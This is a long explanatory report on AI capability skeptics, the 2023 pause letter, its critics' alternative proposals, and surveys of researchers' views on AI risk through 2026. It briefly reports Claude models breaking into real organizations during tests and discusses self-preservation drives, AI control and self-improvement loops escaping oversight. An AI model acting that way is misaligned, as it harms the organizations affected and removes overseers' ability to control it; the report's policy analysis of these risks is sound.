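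Capability skeptics had more to lose than most signatories. Their skepticism would look foolish if AI became as powerful as the letter suggested it might. If it didn't, critics could hold the failed warning against them, even though the skeptics had never expected it to come true.

Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked to have his name removed a day after signing, as scientists began to argue about which demands were best. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reports that he still worried AI was moving too fast for regulators to keep up. Stone had much the same worry and left his name on the letter.

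Signatories mainly replied that nobody agrees with every line of an open letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said you weigh it up, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, also signed without agreeing with everything. People who feared AI far more than the skeptics did had to compromise too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, signed although he thought the letter didn't go far enough.

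Zvi argued that critics were asking too much when they demanded that a short letter settle every later question. He compared their demand to refusing to call for a cease-fire until everyone had agreed on the new trade arrangements. He expected the pause itself to have very little impact on AI progress and valued it almost entirely as a symbol and as groundwork for later cooperation.

A commenter on his post who had seen the letter being prepared had hoped it would serve another purpose, which was to create common knowledge that many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4. People would know about this fear, know that others knew about it, and so on. This can make it easier for someone who privately fears the next model to speak up, because they know they won't be isolated. But if many people signed because they were worried about phishing or job losses, the list exaggerates how many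 fear the next model.

The signatories' reply is a good defense of Stone and Rosman, who had reservations about the letter but wanted developers to slow down. It is a weaker defense of anyone who rejected the main demand without saying so in public. The Big Think columnist explained in public what kind of pause would be enough. The signatory who had not read the whole letter told two students so anonymously, which did nothing to correct the impression their signature had given.

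A later letter made such explanations easier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that in 2026 people working in AI asked the US government to make sure that slowing down would be possible if the technology outran its builders. They particularly feared that AI would speed up its own development. Quite a few added comments about why they had signed (Deseret News, 2026). A skeptic could use such a comment to say that they don't expect such a speedup soon but want the government to be ready in case they are wrong. This would answer much of the objection, at least for readers who look at the comments as well as the number of signatures.

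## Skeptics who refused to sign, and the measures they backed instead

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Its listed authors were Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On March 31, 2023, all four published a statement against the letter.

Bender and her co-authors doubted LLMs at least as much as Marcus did. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to statistics, without reference to their meaning. In her September 2023 talk *ChatGP-why*, Bender covered why language models don't "understand" and finished with regulation and ways to combat hype. She and Marcus both doubted LLMs and wanted regulation, but they disagreed about the letter.

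Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted the statement at length. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They weren't surprised by the Future of Life Institute's part in the letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

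In their view, the harm comes from what companies do with automated systems. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, puts transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices at the center of regulation. The four wanted developers to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and be held responsible for their products' output. Mitchell (2024) later told members of the Senate Judiciary Committee that she supported recourse for people harmed by AI and standards such as C2PA, which attaches a record of origin to a picture or recording.

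Mitchell also told Reuters, for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which made it the largest listed donor. Marcus replied to this kind of criticism that people should judge the letter by its content, and that most signatories had nothing to do with the institute. That is a good answer to concerns about the money, but it doesn't address Mitchell's complaint about the narrative, which was in the text that people signed.

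Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went through the letter's warnings one at a time in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were three of the main risks, but thought the letter described the wrong version of each.

On misinformation, they argued that propaganda had always been harder to spread than to produce. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they expected companies to gain power over workers long before all work disappeared, and mentioned artists who had not been paid for work used to train image generators. On safety, they pointed to the risk of attackers hijacking assistants to leak personal data, which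 required no advance in AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of propaganda has held up better than Marcus's forecast of a "train wreck" in the 2024 election. *At a glance* lists their December 2024 essay, in which they examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

### Whether warnings help the companies

These critics share an argument that goes roughly like this:

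1. The letter credits AI with abilities it doesn't have.
2. This makes the developers look like the makers of something immensely powerful, which brings them investment and political support.
3. Politicians and journalists spend their time on imagined dangers and neglect present harms.
4. Frightened governments let a few companies keep control of AI, since those companies seem best able to contain it.
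5. So the letter does more harm than good, even if some of its demands are sensible.

The first step was reasonable in 2023. The letter's writers took the claim that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" from OpenAI's own GPT-4 paper, and much of the support for it came from exam scores. AI Snake Oil used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the exaggerations of the people it criticizes. But this step has weakened as AI has improved. Someone who warns in 2026 that AI can out-argue debating champions is describing an experimental result. The objection to talk of digital *minds* doesn't weaken in the same way, because it concerns understanding.

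AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete, which encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

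*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a newer example. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speedup to AI help with coding. Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

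A company can profit from a true claim, so the share sale is a reason to ask for the missing evidence, not to assume that METR is wrong. The 2023 letter's effect on share prices is also hard to measure, because investors were already excited about ChatGPT and nobody has shown how much less they would have invested without the letter.

The third step is doubtful where the public is concerned, given the results of the headline experiments, though it may still hold for legislatures.

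The fourth step depends on the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that alarm would lead companies to lock down their models, and OpenAI had already cited the risk of propaganda as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Licensing could also favor large companies, which can afford the lawyers. But a six-month halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have let OpenAI's competitors catch up, which should have made the industry less concentrated, at least for a while.

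Marcus granted that there were legitimate concerns about how "hypey" the letter was, but he said they did not undermine the need to rein in systems that companies were releasing at unprecedented scale. He is right that an exaggerated warning can accompany a real problem. But his reply is a better argument for rules on deployment, which Bender and her co-authors also wanted, than for a pause. He also complained that most critics had proposed no alternative, though these critics proposed several.

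One reader of Marcus's blog admired his earlier explanation of why brittle, mindless systems are dangerous, but felt that it got lost once the letter associated him with people who talk about AGI. Skeptics can attack the companies without lending support to talk of AGI. In September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport objected to the eccentric way a few companies were pursuing AI, but denied that they could achieve superintelligence.

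### LeCun's case against a pause

LeCun's name appeared on the letter, but someone had faked his signature, as PC Gamer reported. China's president, Xi Jinping, was another supposed signatory.

LeCun thought that slowing research would deprive people of the knowledge needed to make AI safer. This fits his view that LLMs are a dead end and that scaling them up won't make them factual or controllable, so researchers need to find a different design. He was willing to regulate products because they can hurt their users. He also came to share the worry about concentration, warning later in 2023 that fear of AI could produce rules that left a few companies in control.

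LeCun's argument is stronger against a general limit on research than against the pause letter, which covered only the largest training runs and asked for more work on accuracy and control. A researcher with a new design could have spent the six-month pause testing it on a small scale. If LLMs are a dead end, six months without bigger ones shouldn't slow science much. LeCun could still say that a pause would accomplish nothing, since he thought the danger it addressed was remote, and that a first limit on research would make later ones easier.

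### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they consider electricity and the internet normal too.

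They distinguish three things that people often confuse: better AI methods, useful products built with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own speed limit. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital then has to find out whether it can trust the result. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

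Organizations also have to change before they gain much from a new technology. Electric power did little for productivity in the nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

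Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods advanced arbitrarily fast, so it is much harder to refute with a benchmark than Marcus's claims about particular tasks. It can still fail if organizations adopt AI quickly for important work and the results also show up quickly. Software, where adoption has been fast, is a partial test. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, which people had only hoped for or feared a year earlier. But he thought these companies were shipping software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remained unclear.

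In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans were already close to the limit. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations, so humans were evidently not close to the limit of persuasiveness. The prediction itself may still hold, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written in advance that people often give to charity voluntarily.

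Their account of misalignment has a similar problem. They argued that a system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a system without common sense would fail early. But the Claude models that broke into real organizations had passed Anthropic's tests before release. The break-ins show that early tests can miss a lot, though they don't refute the argument, because they weren't a catastrophe and they happened during further tests.

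### Resilience instead of limits on who may build AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licenses to build it, export controls on chips, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer "resilience", meaning steps taken in advance to reduce the harm to society when something goes wrong.

For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference depends on how the sender uses it. Making the model refuse would also block honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

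They also think nonproliferation won't last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. If nonproliferation succeeded, most products would depend on a few models, and one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their essay that the best policy can depend on what AI turns out to be. Better accident reporting and whistleblower protection help in either case. Open models promote competition if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Licensing could help contain a superintelligence, but would reduce competition if AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would not choose between such policies with a rule like p × r × H + D > C, because they think nobody has a sound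 basis for estimating p. They also think a state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

That last principle is too strong if it rules out acting on any disputed danger, since reasonable people disagree about most new dangers. A government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide what to do. If it leaves open models unrestricted, it is acting as though the chance of an uncontrollable one is fairly low.

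### What they agreed with the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario also published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write the scenario, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

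Their disagreement about the future was large. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scaling up LLMs in a laboratory would not produce strong AGI, which the group defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They thought it would need long experience of the real world. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Even so, both sides accepted these measures:

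- more research on alignment, plus controls that would still work if alignment failed;
- no autonomous control by current AI over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions;
- mandatory disclosure of developers' safety measures, with independent audits during and after training;
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and a legal safe harbor for independent safety researchers;
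- government experts who can evaluate models and follow the industry;
- support for the spread of useful AI through the economy;
- government monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI inside a company without the public knowing.

The measures don't include a pause, a license or a limit on computing power, probably because the two sides still disagreed about the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and eventually gain abilities that make the other side's calculations irrelevant.

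The group's shared forecasts have held up less well than the measures it backed. The group expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Only six months after it published that forecast, an OpenAI model overturned the belief about unit distances. But audits and whistleblower protection are, if anything, more useful if AI is advancing faster than either side thought.

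### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed the 2025 essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted its account of jobs but thought the risks of AI could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*.

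They conceded that slow adoption protects workers from sudden change but doesn't protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganizing a company. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and they warned that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would be extraordinary on the first two counts, and on the third if a government imposed it by decree. Testing models before release is much less extraordinary by these criteria, and they thought it could give defenders useful time. They called export controls on chips "modest".

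Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection to stronger limits was that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so such limits can gain a few months at most. A supporter of a pause might reply that a hospital could use those months to fix its software. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, but they also describe the American government as bad at passing laws, funding defenses and coordinating agencies. If so, resilience will also be slow to arrive, and a delay will help only if somebody is ready to use it.

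By the summer Narayanan was paying more attention to AI that improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, perhaps caused by such AI. In the September post, he saw no sign that a discontinuity was close. But he thought human control could end if the loop closed fully, leaving people without enough points at which to oversee AI research. He called this loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds.

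This position is notable for someone who had called the pause letter misleading. The measure would restrict a way of developing AI before that method had caused any harm, which is precautionary by the standard of the May essay. It is still much narrower than the pause, because a company could train a model larger than GPT-4 as long as people remained in charge of the process.

In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called resilience the most neglected defense and announced STABL, a nonprofit to study self-improvement, the spread of AI and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Some critics of AI consider even this approach too accommodating. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objected to the word "normal," a very different label from "snake oil," which Narayanan and Kapoor used in their earlier book.

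### What separates signers from refusers

Beliefs about capability explain very little of why some skeptics signed the letter and others refused. Marcus, Bender and LeCun all denied that LLMs understand the world in any depth, but only Marcus signed. The skeptics who refused also did not reject most of what the letter asked for.

| Measure | Refusers who backed it | In the pause letter? |
|---|---|---|
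| Labels or watermarks on synthetic media | Bender, Gebru and co-authors | Yes |
| Making companies answer for harm | Bender, Gebru and co-authors | Yes |
| Independent audits | Narayanan and Kapoor, by 2025 | Yes |
| Safety rules for products | Narayanan and Kapoor; LeCun | Partly, through new regulators |
| Disclosure of training data | Bender, Gebru and co-authors | No |
| Protection of workers who label and filter data | Bender, Gebru and co-authors | No |
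| Pause in training the largest models | None | Yes |

The pause can't be the only reason some skeptics refused to sign the letter. Baeza-Yates disliked the letter for much the same reasons as Bender and Gebru, but he signed it for the attention it would attract. Bender and Gebru expected that attention to go to imaginary minds and to benefit the companies.

They disagreed about whether the attention would help or hurt, which is the sign of A in the rule for signing, q × V + A > K. In the earlier example, signing made sense with A at 3. If A is −3, the left side falls from 2.5 to −3.5 and signing no longer makes sense. Settling this disagreement would take evidence about what lawmakers, investors and reporters do after a warning, which no test of what LLMs can do would provide.

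LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor objected more to the measure itself than to the hype. They thought a limit on training would be useless or harmful however it was worded, so a letter without hype would probably not have won them over. It might have won over Gebru, who later in 2023 signed a statement against AI harms with former White House advisers and Google DeepMind researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

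## How common the combination is among AI researchers

The signatories who spoke to the two MIT students, and the 22 experts on IEEE Spectrum's scorecard, drew attention because they had signed a letter or were already prominent. Their views don't show how many AI researchers doubt current methods and also want restrictions. Surveys of the wider field come closer, but their organizers usually publish the answers to each question separately, so readers can't tell how many respondents hold both views.

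### What two percentages reveal about the overlap

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, about half were in North America, and about 20% were students. The report's introduction doesn't give a response rate.

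According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. By that measure, most were trajectory skeptics. 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control.

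Of the respondents, 76% doubted scaling and 30% didn't oppose a halt. If everyone in that 30% favored a halt, then between 6% and 30% of respondents held both views. The two groups add up to 106% of respondents, so at least 6% must be in both, and the overlap can't be larger than the smaller group. If the two views were unrelated, about 23% (0.76 × 0.30) would hold both.

Most of the people who doubted scaling opposed a halt, since even an overlap of 30% would mean that only 39% of them favored one. The published totals are not enough to determine whether doubters were more or less likely than others to favor a halt. If the overlap was 6%, then 8% of the doubters and everyone who didn't doubt scaling favored one, whereas if it was 30%, nobody outside the doubters did.

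The 30% figure is also uncertain. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or believed nobody could enforce one. Some of the 70% may therefore have favored a halt, and some of the other 30% may have been undecided. If fewer than 24% actually favored a halt, the lower end of the range is zero.

For public control of AGI, the same calculation gives an overlap of between 58% and 76%, so a majority of respondents both doubted scaling and wanted public control. This is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than it seems, because someone who thinks AGI is far off gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only to AGI, as with the superintelligence statement. People may also want public control so that everyone shares the profits, rather than to prevent harm.

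All of this assumes that the same people answered the questions being compared. They probably mostly did, since all three questions are about AGI, but respondents could choose which parts of the survey to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the part on reasoning, and 31% answered the part on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives a figure of 36% for another part. If a third of the sample answered the part on AGI, that would be about 160 people, and a result of 30% would have a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, not counting any bias from who chose to answer.

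AAAI also found that 60.62% of those who answered the part on ethics and safety favored regulation to address safety. Combining this with the 76% would be a mistake, because the two groups may have had few members in common.

### Clusters of belief

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, directly examined which beliefs go together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded, two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

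Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least half agreed with the second statement but not the first. Those who didn't agree that existing methods could produce AGI include people who were neutral, and being concerned about catastrophic risks is not the same as supporting a measure against them.

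In the same survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have given both answers. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, as Marcus often does, or they may have answered quickly without noticing the tension.

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could just turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a self-preservation drive, and put more weight on safety research.

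Field's two clusters differ mainly over whether people could control a powerful AI. Field does not use doubt about current methods to describe either one, and someone in either cluster can doubt that LLMs will become AGI. Marcus fits neither cluster well, since he thinks today's systems are poor tools and still wants them restricted.

The clusters are also looser than one would expect from their labels. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

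A third of respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these safety concepts. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the concepts, but the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

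The safety researchers in the sample had more faith in current methods than the others, with an average agreement of 3.57 out of 5, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. They were also more likely to want AGI built "eventually, but not soon", with three quarters choosing this, against 40% of academics. This hints that doubt about current methods and support for caution do not go together among specialists, but the sample had only ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field also belonged to.

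### The survey behind the 3% figure

A team at University College London surveyed a much larger group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of the number emailed. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey.

They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

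The other 97% of researchers did not necessarily dismiss extinction, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but is certain that it will help criminals, might well write "criminals". The categories are also narrow. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, wrote that the 3% doesn't give the full picture for this reason. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment still gives a small minority, at most 12%, since one answer could count in several categories.

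Some answers are close to the view this report is about. One respondent was not worried about a rogue superintelligence, only about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". Weizenbaum's worry that people attribute human traits to AI was rare by comparison. It was the main worry of about 0.5% of respondents, although another 3.0% named blind trust or careless use.

Unlike most survey teams, O'Donovan and colleagues also compared answers across questions. When they asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the biggest worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who didn't.

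People who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the whole sample opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. People who doubted that AGI was inevitable were therefore less keen on speed, although they were also less worried about extinction. If fear of extinction were the main reason for wanting to slow down, one would expect the less worried group to be keener on speed.

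This is the best evidence in any of these surveys that doubt and caution go together, though it has several weaknesses. The team didn't define AGI. Someone like LeCun can think AGI will certainly arrive, but not through LLMs, while someone else can think LLMs would lead to AGI but that governments could stop it. General enthusiasm for AI could also explain the pattern, because people who thought AGI was inevitable saw more benefits in AI overall. A person who doesn't want AI developed as fast as possible may still oppose every restriction.

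The same overlap calculation works for all three surveys, with the same assumption about who answered.

| Survey | Doubt | View on risk or restriction | Share holding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Scaling unlikely to produce AGI: 76% | Did not oppose a halt: 30% | 6–30% |
| AAAI | Scaling unlikely to produce AGI: 76% | Public control of AGI: 82% | 58–76% |
| Field | Did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI: 73% | Build AGI "eventually, but not soon", or never: 49% | 22–49% |
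| Field | Did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI: 73% | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophe: 77% | 50–73% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Disagreed that AGI is inevitable: 24% | AI's creators should be responsible for its impacts: about 67% | 0–24% |

Many AI researchers doubt AI's capabilities but also have some concern about its risks or support a mild demand, and they may well be the majority. A minority, possibly a small one, combine that doubt with support for stopping AGI research. None of the rows covers the pause letter's main demand.

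### Asking for probabilities instead

The best-known surveys of AI researchers asked for forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at top venues. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent that year gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Nearly half of respondents (48%) gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

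These results are consistent with the 3%. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and were certain of fraud, the median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

Forecasts of when AI would match people depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and got 2116. The year before, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. Anyone counting capability skeptics by their timelines would therefore find far more of them with the second question. Timelines also don't show whether a forecaster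 expected LLMs or some other method to reach that point.

Critics object more to the extinction question. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and doesn't let them describe risk in other terms.

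Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, answered many of the criticisms in the group's *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and the organizers paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. That is a strong reply to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because someone who has never considered a question may write 5% just to fill in the form.

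AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and was still preparing the results for publication in October 2025.

### Forecasters who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. The concerned half put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at a median of 20%, and the skeptical half at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had changed its estimate much. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might reduce the disagreement, but the best one was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point.

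Both sides nonetheless thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, not that it would become highly capable, so someone like Marcus wouldn't necessarily share their 0.12% estimate. The two sides were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%.

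The institute's newer project is LEAP, a panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports answers they gave in 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more that AI would by then solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

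All the survey answers here are from 2025 or earlier, before an OpenAI model overturned the belief about unit distances. The AAAI figure of 76% could be much lower today, or it could have stayed about the same among people who think success in mathematics is weak evidence of general intelligence.

The institute initially reported that the panel's experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected that the experts had not given probabilities. They had predicted what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would pick a slower scenario. The institute later corrected the wording in its report.

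### What would answer the question

A useful survey would ask each person about both their doubts about AI capabilities and their support for measures against AI risk, and publish the cross-tabulation. It would ask separately about doubts over performance, understanding and future progress. It would also have to name particular measures, such as a six-month limit on the largest training runs or mandatory testing before release, because "Should AI be regulated?" is too vague to distinguish LeCun's position from Marcus's.

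If the true overlap is about 20%, roughly 700 complete answers from a random sample would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. At the response rates above, that means inviting between 5,000 and 16,000 researchers. More invitations wouldn't help if non-respondents think differently from respondents, so the organizers would also need to follow up with some of the non-respondents.

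Asking the same people again each year would show how individuals' views change, which a single survey cannot. Suppose doubt about scaling fell from 76% to 56% while support for a halt stayed at 30%. The totals would be the same whether nobody changed their mind about the halt or many former doubters began to support one while an equal number of other people stopped.

The difference matters because people who support restrictions for different reasons should react differently as AI improves. Someone who backed a pause in case their skepticism was mistaken should back it more strongly once they stop being skeptical, while someone who backed it because the systems were unreliable should lose interest if the systems become dependable, unless they find a new reason. LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it could test this at little cost by adding a few questions about policy.

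## Gary Marcus's positions from 2022 to 2026

Marcus had been criticizing neural networks for more than twenty years before he signed the pause letter. In his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued for combining neural networks with symbols, the explicit codes and rules that ordinary software runs on. Researchers now call such combinations neurosymbolic AI.

Marcus brought his criticism of deep learning to a wider public with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT came out. Deep learning trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. He thought it worked best when a rough answer was good enough, such as when searching for photos of a rabbit on a phone. He was much more wary of using it in cars and hospitals, where one error can kill.

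OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably with more data and larger networks. Marcus replied that they had measured how well a model predicts words, which isn't comprehension, and that the trend might not last. He and Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus found hope in a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program easily beat the best deep-learning entries.

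The table shows what he said over the next four and a half years.

| Date | Claims about capability | Estimates of risk | Measures supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning may be near its limits and needs symbols | Dangerous where one error can cost a life | Caution in high-stakes uses |
| April–May 2023 | Neural networks don't understand the world | Worry up from 6 to 9 out of 10 | Ban on wide deployment; US and international agencies |
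| June 2023 | Developers don't control their systems well | Not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now" | Updated copyright law; didn't sign the extinction statement |
| 2024 | LLMs will never be reliable | Even a 5% chance of being wrong about scaling is reason to prepare | A regulator like the FDA; California's SB 1047 |
| February–July 2025 | Pure scaling has failed to produce AGI | Extinction below 1% in May, about 3% in July | Liability, audits, malpractice standards, treaties |
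| September 2026 | LLMs are often right but never trustworthy | Low p(doom), high p(dystopia) | Boycott; pause on AI that people can't trust |
| October–November 2026 | AI's mathematical results are amazing but may not generalize | AI will cause deaths | More than self-regulation |

### The measure he preferred in 2023

In April 2023 Marcus wrote that he had signed the pause letter despite misgivings. He thought it was "too hypey" about AGI and that nobody knew how to apply its main criterion, and he hadn't expected a moratorium. He signed because he thought it was time for people to speak up together. By the time he saw the letter, its text was final and about 30 prominent people had signed it.

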